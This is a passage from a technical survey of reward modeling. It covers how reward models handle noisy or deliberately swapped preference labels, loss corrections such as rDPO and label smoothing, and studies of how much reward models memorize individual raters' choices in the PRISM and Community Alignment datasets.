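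*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small model that predicts whether people prefer responses that draw on personal information about them. It correctly predicted 72.8 percent of 291 clear preferences from participants outside its training data. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later. When they had first called one response much better, they picked it again 74 percent of the time. The model therefore predicted clear preferences nearly as well as a person's own earlier choice did, without having trained on that person's choices. This comparison is rough because the repeat test covered only 46 such pairs.

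### Few public data sets identify the rater

Researchers outside the large companies have little data for such tests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that preference data available for analysis typically consist of prompts, responses and labels, and only sometimes include rater IDs. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that contracts with data vendors often forbid publication by default, and that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them.

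PRISM identifies its raters, but it has many participants who each made few choices, averaging about 41 pairs per person in the version Verhoeven and colleagues used. If InstructGPT's contractors shared the work equally, each ranked responses to about 830 prompts, which yields between 5,000 and 30,000 pairs. A model has far more opportunity to learn a rater's habits from thousands of pairs, so a small gap on PRISM is only weak evidence that the gap would be small for data from a few prolific contractors.

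The summary comparisons are a better match. The 40 workers in that experiment made about 4,000 judgments each, and Bose and colleagues trained on at most 150 from each. Training a complete reward model on half of each worker's judgments would nearly repeat OpenAI's test on public data. Researchers could then use new pairs for both groups and report accuracy for each rater.

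## Reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels

Researchers can measure a reward model's memorization of individual votes by marking the losing response as the winner in a random share of the training pairs. They then train the model and count how many of these false labels it reproduces. The text gives no clue to which labels are false, so a model that reproduces unusually many of them must have memorized some. This measures memorization more directly than a test on held-out raters, which can't show how many individual votes a model has stored.

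The technique comes from image classification. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 small photographs, each with a label drawn at random from ten categories. The networks learned to reproduce essentially every label, although they did no better than guessing on new photographs. Common safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, didn't stop the networks from memorizing the labels.

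In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave random labels to only some of the training images. Accuracy on new images peaked early in training, then fell as the networks fit the random labels. The networks learned patterns shared by many examples before they learned the exceptions, which is one reason to train a reward model for only one pass through the data.

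Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 random labels for every correct one in a set of handwritten digits. Their networks still recognized more than 90 percent of new digits. Of 101 labels for a picture of a 7, about 11 will be 7 and about 10 will be each of the other digits, so with enough data the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. A network can therefore store many false labels and still do well on new cases, as long as the errors don't favor any particular wrong answer.

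Randomizing a preference label leaves it unchanged half the time, because the label has only two possible values. Randomizing 50 percent of labels therefore does the same damage as swapping 25 percent, and swapping 50 percent leaves no information in the labels.

### Why random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it

Write p for the share of the rater pool that prefers A to B, and ε for the share of labels that researchers swap at random. A recorded vote for A is either a real vote for A that they left alone or a vote for B that they swapped:

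P(recorded vote for A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Swapping labels at random moves every preference probability towards 1/2 by the same proportion. If a quarter of the labels are swapped, a response that 80 percent of raters prefer receives 65 percent of the recorded votes. The more popular response stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped.

The best-fitting score difference is the log odds of a recorded vote for A. When every rater prefers A, the original votes have no finite best fit, but randomly swapping a fraction ε of them makes the best fit ln((1 − ε) / ε). With 25 percent of votes swapped, this is ln 3, or 1.10. The table lists the best-fitting difference for other cases. It also lists roughly how many times more votes it takes to detect a close preference, calculated as 1 / (1 − 2ε)².

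| Labels swapped | True difference of 1 | True difference of 2 | Everyone prefers A | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The calculation assumes that many votes affect the same score difference. A model that fits each vote separately can still make each difference arbitrarily large, and in the wrong direction if somebody swapped the label.

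### How many swapped labels a reward model stores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, swapped 25 percent of the training labels in the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained small language models from Google on the result for 10,000 steps and measured accuracy separately on each part of the data. The approximate figures for two such models are:

| Pairs | Agreement with the label |
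|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% |
| Training pairs with original labels | 90% |
| New pairs from the same source | 77% |
| New pairs with summaries by other models | 71% |

A model unaffected by the swaps would agree with the original labels about 77 percent of the time and match only 23 percent of the swapped ones. The observed match of 45 to 49 percent implies that the model memorized roughly three in ten swapped labels and treated the rest like unseen pairs.

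The same arithmetic suggests that original labels were easier for the models to memorize than swapped ones. The models would have got about 23 in every 100 original labels wrong without training on those pairs, but they got only 10 wrong after training. They had therefore learned 57 percent of the labels they would otherwise have missed. Original labels are probably easier because a model's mistakes are mostly on close pairs, where a small change in score can reverse the ranking. A random swap often contradicts an obvious preference, so learning it takes a much larger change. Human raters probably dissent mostly on close pairs too. If so, a reward model might memorize more than three in ten of their dissenting votes.

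That extrapolation is uncertain because no human supplied these labels. A larger language model, PaLM-L, made all the choices, prompted to reason before answering. Ramé and colleagues cite evidence that it performs about as well as human labelers. But with only one judge, there were no individual raters whose habits a reward model could learn, so the experiment measures only how reward models memorize label noise.

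The swaps also made predictions on new text less accurate. On summaries by other models, reward models trained with swaps were right about 71 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for those trained on the original labels. With unlimited data, random swaps would not change the rankings. Here, they either reduced the useful evidence in the limited data or led the models to learn false clues that affected other pairs.

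### Averaging weights removes some of what was stored

The paper's main purpose was to test weight averaged reward models (WARM), a method of combining reward models. WARM trains several reward models from the same pretrained language model, each with the data in a different order and slightly different settings, then averages their weights to form a single model. The usual alternative, an ensemble, keeps the models separate and averages their scores.

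The weight-averaged model was a few points less accurate than the ensemble on the swapped training labels, so it had memorized fewer of them. It was also slightly less accurate on the original training labels. The two methods were about equal on new pairs from the same source, and weight averaging did better on summaries from other models.

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified two-layer model. The first layer detects features of the text, and the second decides how much each feature adds to the score. Suppose each training run has probability p of learning to use a certain feature. In a run that learns it, both layers handle the feature and it contributes fully, while in any other run it contributes nothing. Averaging the scores from many runs therefore gives the feature a weight of p.

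Averaging the weights gives a different result from ensembling because it averages each layer separately. If a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, the averaged first layer responds to it at strength p, and the averaged second layer multiplies that response by p again, so the feature's final weight is p². A feature that every run learns, such as a preference for accurate summaries, keeps its full weight under either method. If only one run in five uses some odd phrase to fit a swapped label, the phrase has a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble but 0.04 in the weight-averaged model. In a network with more layers, the phrase's weight would be even smaller.

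The formula holds for a very large number of runs, but this test averaged only two. If only one of the two runs has learned a feature, that feature has a weight of 1/2 in the ensemble and 1/4 in the averaged model, so the advantage is smaller but still there. The explanation also assumes that features don't overlap, which isn't true of a real language model.

Weight averaging would probably do little to remove a rater quirk that the model has learned as a pattern. All the runs train on the same choices, so if Tom judges half of the cooking prompts, every run can learn that exclamation marks count against a response there. Then p is close to 1, and averaging treats Tom's preference like a preference for accuracy. It might work better to give each run the choices of different raters, since fewer runs would then learn any one person's habit, but the experiment didn't include this.

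### From 10 percent swaps to 50 percent

The harm to a reward model depends on the share of false labels. Wu found that people often don't notice when somebody reverses their choice. Wu then swapped 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain 160,800 training pairs, and trained two models on the data for one pass each. The models were DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion.

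Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, on 8,552 new pairs with unswapped labels. According to a curve fitted to the results, DeBERTa loses half its margin when 16.3 percent of the training labels are swapped, and Gemma when 32.6 percent are. Accuracy changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, and DeBERTa was still right more than 61 percent of the time with 30 percent swapped.

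Wu considers this a serious weakness in the usual checks, because a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice that one label in ten was false. That's true, but a shrinking margin with steady accuracy is also what the derivation predicts for a model that handles random swaps well. The margin shrinks because a model should be less confident when more of its labels contradict one another. Accuracy holds steady because it depends only on which response scores higher, and random swaps don't reverse that.

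DeBERTa's result roughly matches the formula's prediction if most of the original score differences are between 2 and 3. Gemma's is harder to explain, because a model with the best possible fit would lose at least half its margin by the time 25 percent of the labels were swapped, whatever its original score differences. Gemma may not have reached its best fit in a single pass over the original labels, which would make its starting margin too small. It may also have been overconfident when trained on the swapped labels. The estimate is rough because it comes from only three training runs at each of five swap rates.

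Many individual rankings changed even though accuracy stayed fairly steady. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3 percent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 percent from wrong to right. With 30 percent swapped, the model ranked 20.4 percent of pairs differently. Some of these changes might have occurred between two runs on identical labels, especially on pairs with nearly equal scores.

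The models also relied more on length when labels were swapped. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them swapped. Perhaps false labels leave less evidence, which makes subtle qualities harder to detect, while length remains easy to measure. If so, random errors by individual raters could strengthen a shared bias, even though the errors favor neither long nor short responses.

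These swaps add to whatever errors the data already contained. If 20 percent of Anthropic's labels were already wrong, swapping 16.3 percent of all labels at random would make about 30 percent wrong, because some swaps correct an existing error. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the original error rate with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. It flagged 39 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data and 48 percent in SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit, but only 3.6 percent in the original HelpSteer.

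Those first two figures almost certainly overstate the errors. The analysis covers 321,600 items of Anthropic's data, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so it apparently labels each response good or bad separately. But a rejected response can be good and still lose to a better one, and Cleanlab would flag that response's "bad" label as implausible even if every rater had chosen correctly.

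### Whether larger models store more

A larger model can store more false labels, but it can also represent text better and find the common pattern with less evidence. Wu's result seems to favor the larger model, since Gemma kept its margin at twice DeBERTa's swap rate, but the two models also differ in design, pretraining and learning rate, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. A larger margin on new pairs also doesn't mean that a model has stored fewer swaps.

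Pan and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes, training reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of safety judgments, after changing some labels. The uncorrected model explained 65 percent of the variation in the test labels when it used a 7-billion-parameter language model, and 69 percent when it used a 72-billion-parameter one. Another family of language models showed a similar improvement, from 64 to 68 percent.

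This is weak evidence that large models resist noise. The researchers froze each language model and trained only a small network on its output, so the part that could memorize labels had almost the same capacity each time. The larger models' output may have represented the responses better, in which case they would also have done better without any swapped labels.

Model capacity probably doesn't limit memorization in practice, since even DeBERTa has more than 500 parameters for each of Wu's training pairs. The learning rate, the number of passes through the data and how often a response appears may all matter more, as OpenAI's overfitting on shuffled rankings suggests. A good test of the effect of model size would fine-tune several complete models from the same family and report how many of the swapped training labels each one reproduces. Ramé and colleagues reported this for only one size,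 and Wu tested two models but only on new pairs.

### Errors that favor one side

Random swaps imitate Ines's slip well but Tom's quirk poorly. Take 1,000 pairs whose responses differ only by an exclamation mark, and suppose raters split evenly. If researchers swap 25 percent of the labels at random, the plain response still wins about 500 times. If Tom judges 25 percent of the pairs instead, he picks the plain response in all 250 of his, and it wins half of the other 750, for a total of 625. The score difference that best fits the labels rises from zero to 0.51.

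More data would shrink the effect of the random swaps but not the effect of Tom's choices. Chance alone typically moves the best-fitting difference by about 0.06 with 1,000 pairs and by about 0.006 with 100,000. The difference due to Tom stays at 0.51 as long as he judges the same share of pairs.

A small amount of consistently biased data can do more harm than a large amount of random error. In *From Lists to Emojis* (ACL 2025), Xuanchang Zhang, Wei Xiong and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn a strong preference for a format such as bold text or lists when biased pairs make up less than 1 percent of its training data. The share of biased pairs in the whole data set matters less than their share among pairs where the two responses differ in that format.

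Suppose the choice depends on bold text in only 1,000 of 100,000 pairs. If a habit decides 500 of these in favor of bold and the other 500 split evenly, bold wins 75 percent of these comparisons and the best-fitting reward difference is 1.10, even though the biased pairs are only 0.5 percent of the data. Swapping 500 labels at random across the whole set would give bold text no advantage and would hardly weaken any other preference.

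One rater can have this effect only if the feature appears mainly in that rater's pairs, as a rare format might in a subject that only one specialist judges. The experiment with bold text and lists added biased data on purpose, so it doesn't show how often a single rater produces enough biased data to have this effect.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random and feature-dependent label swaps in a simulation. Each comparison had several numerical features, and the true preference was a weighted sum of them, so they could measure the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees in both versions of the experiment. When they swapped between 10 and 40 percent of labels at random, the average angle for the ordinary logistic model, which corresponds to DPO, was 22 degrees.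 When the chance of a swap depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle was 34 degrees. Random swaps mostly made the learned preference weaker and less precise, while feature-dependent swaps led the model to give weight to the irrelevant feature.

The effect also depends on which pairs have false labels, but the evidence conflicts on which errors matter most. Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin for both models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do the most damage. In Luo's simulation, however, swapping 5 to 10 percent of labels, all on clear-cut comparisons, nearly doubled the angle between the learned and true preferences.

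Wu's finding is puzzling because a near tie carries little information whichever response the label favors. The experiment swapped every label in the targeted group, so no correctly labeled close pairs remained to contradict the false ones. The swaps therefore acted more like a consistent rule for close pairs than like occasional mistakes. But the same is true of the clear pairs, so this can't fully explain the finding.

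### Correcting the loss for a known rate of swaps

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, a change to the loss can undo the shrinkage. Write L(d) for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when the recorded winner's score is higher by d, and L(−d) for the loss that the opposite label would give. The corrected loss is

L_corrected(d) = [(1 − ε) L(d) − ε L(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose a pair's original label favors A. The recorded label favors A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging the corrected losses for the two cases, weighted by these probabilities, cancels the L(−d) terms and leaves exactly L(d). On average, the model is therefore trained as if no labels had been swapped. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied this idea to DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*, and their version is called rDPO.

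Two other corrections use the known swap rate, ε. Forward correction keeps the Bradley–Terry scores unchanged but accounts for swaps when predicting the probability of a recorded vote for A, which becomes (1 − ε)P(A over B) + ε P(B over A). This is Crowd-BT with the same reliability for every rater. Label smoothing treats each recorded vote for A as 1 − ε of a vote for A and ε of a vote for B. The table compares the losses for a single recorded vote for A when ε is 0.25.

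| Score difference in favor of A | Ordinary loss | rDPO | Forward correction | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 4.55 | 1.30 | 2.30 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 0.29 | −0.26 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Very large | approaches 0 | falls without limit | approaches 0.29 | rises without limit |

The rDPO column shows a risk of using the corrected loss when each pair has only one label. The ordinary loss levels off as the score difference grows, but the corrected loss keeps falling at a steady rate. For a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the corrected loss therefore rewards memorizing the label even more, whether or not the label is correct. The correction is right on average over many labels, but that doesn't stop such a model from memorizing individual ones.

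Forward correction is safer in this respect. When the model scores B far above A, a small change in the scores hardly changes the predicted probability of a recorded vote for A, so a single contrary vote has little influence on training. The label-smoothing loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.10 and penalizes anything larger, which prevents extreme scores. But smoothing doesn't undo the effect of the swaps. If everyone prefers A and a quarter of the labels are swapped, the best-fitting difference is already only 1.10 without smoothing, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.51.

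A single correction for the whole data set can restore the size of the scores, but it doesn't correct which features raise them. In Luo's simulation with random swaps, rDPO reduced the total error in the learned weights from 0.63 to 0.41 of their true size, but the angle between the learned and true weights stayed at 22 degrees. When the swaps depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle stayed at 34 degrees. The correction would also leave the effect of Tom's choices in place, because it assumes that errors are equally common everywhere, and he makes his only where there is an exclamation mark.

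### Giving each label its own error rate

Some recent methods estimate a separate error rate for each example. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for labels that mark a single response as good or bad. It uses two rates in a more general version of the corrected loss, one for good responses recorded as bad and one for bad responses recorded as good.

The noisy labels alone aren't enough to determine these rates, so the method also needs a small set of labels that the developer trusts (5 percent of the data in the experiments). A small network estimates the error rates for each example, and the program uses them to estimate the true labels. It then compares these estimated labels with the trusted ones using optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is larger when the texts differ or the labels disagree.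 Training adjusts the estimated rates until the total mismatch is low.

The researchers created false labels at rates that varied with the text, then measured how much of the variation in correct test labels each model explained. A value of 1 means the model's predictions were perfect, and a negative value means they were worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
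|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, separate rates | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Corrected loss, separate rates | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using separate rates helped most, as expected when errors vary between examples. Forward correction did worse here than the corrected loss, although it behaves better on isolated labels. Training ended when results on a validation set stopped improving, which would have limited the memorization that the corrected loss makes more likely.

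The harder problem is deciding which labels to trust. Pan and colleagues illustrate varying error rates with two replies to someone who needs support, one offering practical steps and the other sympathy. They say both are appropriate, yet treat practical help as the true preference and the choice of sympathy as a departure from it. If the trusted labels came from someone who shared that view, the method would learn to correct a legitimate difference of taste.

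Their earlier method, SelectiveRM, needs no trusted labels. It also uses optimal transport, but matches only part of the data and leaves out examples whose labels disagree with those of similar texts. This would often exclude Farah's labels along with Ines's. It could also fail to exclude Tom's if he judged most of the prompts on some subject, because his labels would agree with one another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the method may fail when errors look like a systematic pattern.

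Raters can supply some of the missing information by saying how strongly they prefer a response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that counts the strongest preference as 95 percent of a vote for the chosen response and the weakest as 65 percent. This is label smoothing with a different rate for each pair. The best-fitting score difference is then 2.94 for a single strong vote and 0.62 for a single weak one, so neither leads to infinite scores. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick such percentages by hand, and propose learning the boundaries between levels of preference from the data, though Tom could still call his preference strong under either method.

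### Finding the false labels from the model's own scores

Luo and colleagues give each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A label with a weight of 1 is used as given, one with a weight of 1/2 has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 is reversed. Training begins with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the policy and lowering the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the policy. Labels that match the policy, or conflict with it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1.

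Having only one vote per pair limits how well any such method can identify swapped labels. Suppose that 10 percent of labels are swapped and raters split two to one on a pair. Even someone who knew both figures could give a recorded minority vote only an 18 percent chance of being a swap. If 95 percent of raters agreed, the chance would be 68 percent. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every swap among n comparisons requires score differences of about ln n. For 100,000 pairs that is 11.5, which means that only about one rater in 100,000 would dissent.

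In the researchers' simulation, when only clear-cut comparisons had false labels, the method flagged 95 percent of the swaps and less than 1 percent of the correct labels. With a real language model and random swaps in 10 to 30 percent of its training pairs, the method flagged only about 30 percent of the swaps, along with 11 to 13 percent of the unswapped labels. At least half of the labels it flagged hadn't been swapped.

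*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also uses the policy's own scores, dividing each label's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is really a tie. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method assigned 26.5 percent of the total weight to reversal when 5 percent of the labels had been swapped, and 47 percent when 30 percent had been swapped. Some of the excess may reflect errors already in the data, and the method acts on only part of this weight. Still, if the policy has learned the majority's taste, the method will tend to treat a minority's votes as reversed.

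Cho and colleagues report that when 20 percent of labels were swapped, their method ranked a swapped label as more suspicious than an unswapped one 73 percent of the time. When Luo and colleagues tested that method on a smaller model, it found swapped pairs no better than chance. At swap rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, swapped pairs made up 10, 20 and 30 percent of its corrections. For Luo and colleagues' own method, the shares were 26, 43 and 51 percent.

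The two methods nevertheless produced about equally good policies in that comparison, and both beat ordinary DPO even without added swaps. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the policy from becoming too confident in any single label, which doesn't require knowing whether the label is false.

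## PRISM and Community Alignment: measuring what reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much reward models memorize people's real choices, whereas experiments with swapped labels measure how well the models memorize errors that researchers planted. They trained the same model many times, leaving out different people's choices each time. This required data that record who made each choice, so they used PRISM and Community Alignment.

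### Two data sets in which raters write the prompts

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt. The rater placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies per turn. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

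*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset built by researchers at Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. A single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote four replies at each turn, and the rater picked the best. Each choice yields only three preference pairs, which match the chosen reply with each of the other three, because the data don't show how the rater would rank those three. Verhoeven and colleagues used a balanced, English-language subset of the data.

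| | PRISM | Community Alignment, part used |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,396 | about 770 |
| Conversations | 8,000 | 17,800 |
| Turns | 27,200 | 45,800 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Average pairs per rater | 41 | 178 |
| Models that wrote the replies | 21 | 1 |

Neither project told raters what a good response looks like. Meta told its raters to rely only on their own opinion. It removed more than 350 people after checking for inattention and careless explanations, not for unusual taste. Tom and Farah would both have passed these checks, but OpenAI's screening might have excluded them.

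A rater's taste appears in the data only if the replies differ in a way that matters to that person. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values, as they did for Community Alignment, raised this to 60 percent. Using many models, as PRISM did, helped little. They also used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to favor traditional answers. It beat the original model 56 percent of the time when trained on PRISM's replies and 81 percent when trained on the deliberately varied ones. If individual taste turns out to matter little in PRISM, one reason may be that its replies gave people little to disagree about.

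### With the pair and without it

Counterfactual memorization is the probability a model gives to the recorded choice when the pair was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not:

CM = average P(recorded choice, pair in training) − average P(recorded choice, pair held out).

Suppose a reward model gives a rater's choice a probability of 0.95 when trained on that choice and 0.55 when not. The difference is 0.40, so the model predicts the choice confidently only after training on it. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93, the difference is 0.02, because the model can learn to predict the choice from other data. The model's predictions on its training data can't distinguish these cases, since the probability is 0.95 in both.

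The difference alone doesn't show whether the model is right. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28 also differ by 0.02, but the model gets that choice wrong either way. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analyzed the two probabilities separately. The same subtraction can be done with accuracy, and in Ramé and colleagues' experiment it gives about 0.24 for swapped labels and 0.13 for original ones.

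Verhoeven and colleagues built the reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 2 percent of the total. They made 25 subsets of each data set and trained one reward model on each subset. They assigned whole raters to subsets, so all of a rater's pairs were in the same 20 subsets and absent from the other five.

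The models made three passes through the data, although they predicted new choices best after one. Accuracy on new choices then fell from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues chose the longer training to give memorization time to develop, whereas most developers stop after one pass. Using LoRA probably reduced memorization, since most of the earlier studies they cite found that models trained with it memorize less than fully trained ones. The results are therefore a better guide to which kinds of pair a model memorizes than to how much a commercial reward model would memorize.

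### Which pairs the models memorized

Most pairs show little counterfactual memorization. They cluster where both probabilities are close to 1, and large differences are rare. The average difference may still be considerable, because the models get 37 percent of held-out PRISM choices wrong. If they fitted 90 percent of their training pairs, for example, their accuracy would be 27 points higher on those pairs than on held-out ones.

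To find out what the memorized pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues used software to label each response for 84 features, including length, emotional tone and whether it did what the user asked. They added the data sets' information about raters and models. They then trained a small network to predict from these features how much each pair was memorized, and used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The features explained 39 percent of the variation in memorization in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

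The table shows the average size of each group's contribution to three predictions: the probability in training, the probability when held out, and the difference between them. The numbers aren't probabilities, but a larger number means the group matters more to that prediction.

| Group of features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | PRISM, memorization | Community, in training | Community, held out | Community, memorization |
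|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the replies | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Width of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Facts about the rater | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

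Which models wrote the two replies matters most in PRISM. The reward models were not given this information, but they could infer it from the replies' style. At least two thirds of PRISM pairs compare replies by different models, because the later turns, where one model writes both replies, can supply at most 19,200 pairs. The reward models' ranking of the 21 models that wrote replies closely matched the raters' ranking.

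A reward model that predicts preferences from which model wrote each reply will be wrong when the weaker model gives the better answer. Suppose one model's replies beat another's 80 percent of the time, and the reward model has learned only this. For comparisons held out of training, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.8 when the stronger model won and 0.2 when the weaker one did. If training on those comparisons raises both probabilities to 0.95, the increases are 0.15 and 0.75. The weaker model's win accounts for most of the memorization, even if every rater would have preferred its reply.

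In PRISM, the width of a preference is the gap between the two slider ratings. As the gap widens, the model gives the preferred response a higher probability on pairs it trained on, but its probability on held-out pairs hardly changes unless the gap is extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a model should predict obvious cases from general rules and memorize only close ones. They suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss is responsible, because a model can lower it by pushing scores further apart on pairs it already gets right.

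The training loss could also explain at least part of the link between margin and training probability in PRISM. The loss included the rater's stated margin, a method from Llama 2 that requires a larger score difference, by up to 1, for pairs that the rater placed further apart. For example, an extra difference of 1 raises a probability from 0.88 to 0.95.

A pair with a wide gap also isn't necessarily easy. If these pairs were obvious to everyone, the model should have learned to predict them from other raters' choices, and the held-out probability would rise with the gap. Some raters use more of the slider than others. Tom could rate a response with an exclamation mark at 5 and the plain one at 90, and other people's data wouldn't help the model predict that.

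The loss used for Community Alignment had no margin, and width still matters most there. But raters only picked a favorite, so Verhoeven and colleagues had to infer the width from how other people chose among the same replies. They could do this only where several people had received the same prompt, which they estimate happened about 2 percent of the time. These held-out pairs also weren't entirely new to the model, because the training data usually still included other people's choices between the same replies.

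Facts about the rater, such as age, education and politics, contribute little to memorization in PRISM but are the second-largest contributor in Community Alignment. Most of the effect there comes from people with no more than secondary education. Their English and topics didn't differ noticeably from other raters', but nearly nine in ten of them came from a second recruitment wave. Meta ran that wave in September and October 2025, about five months after the first, and it brought in more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorized this trait through the group's prompts and choices.

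The design makes that conclusion doubtful. Each subset leaves out about a fifth of the raters, so when one person from the second wave is absent, most of the others are still in the training data. If the model had learned a trait shared by the whole group, it could apply that trait to the absent member, and the two probabilities would be close. A large difference suggests that the model learned something particular to each person or each pair.

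Inconsistent choices by this group's raters could also explain the results. A model predicts such choices poorly when they are held out, and can fit them only by memorizing each one. Consistent with this explanation, the models predicted this group's choices less well than others' even after training on them. But the same could happen if the group's members had strong tastes that differed from one another, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations.

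### Short answers and refusals as exceptions

The models rely more on length and compliance for held-out pairs, where they have no other cues to use, than for pairs they trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as overgeneralizing a shortcut and then memorizing its exceptions.

Suppose the model has learned to prefer longer responses and gives the long answer to the egg question a probability of 0.8 when the votes on it are held out. Training on Joel's vote for the long answer might raise that vote's probability from 0.8 to 0.95, a difference of 0.15. Training on Farah's vote for the short answer might raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.9, a difference of 0.70. The model now reproduces Farah's vote, but it may still prefer the long response to the next question about eggs. If so, fitting her vote does nothing for people who share her taste.

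Length had this effect in PRISM even though replies were supposed to stay within 50 words. In Community Alignment the effect was weak, and different measures of length gave conflicting results, so the evidence comes mainly from PRISM.

Similarly, the models readily predicted choices of a response that did what the user asked, but they had to memorize cases where the rater preferred a refusal or a disclaimer. A rater who thinks an assistant should stay out of party politics would often look like an exception. This finding also depends on PRISM, since fewer than one in 5,000 Community Alignment pairs had one response that refused outright and one that didn't.

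Other evidence suggests that reward models can score such features more highly than raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, examined length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with human choices but at +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. Joel's taste for length can't explain why a model favors long answers when raters on the whole mildly dislike them. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained models on extra pairs designed to counter these preferences, the models' average disagreement with human judgments fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

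Verhoeven and colleagues also searched for features without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each pair using a few recurring patterns, and used a language model to describe those patterns. In PRISM, the most memorized pairs tended to have a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. Opinionated replies on controversial political subjects were more typical of pairs that had middling probabilities both when they were in the training data and when they were held out.

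Political questions are where raters' opinions should conflict most, so this is some evidence that open disagreement doesn't produce the strongest memorization. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is tentative, and the patterns the method found in Community Alignment were much less distinct.

### Storing a vote or learning a voter

The two probabilities could differ greatly because the model stored the particular pair, or because it learned the rater's habits from that rater's other pairs. Leaving out all of a rater's pairs removes both sources.

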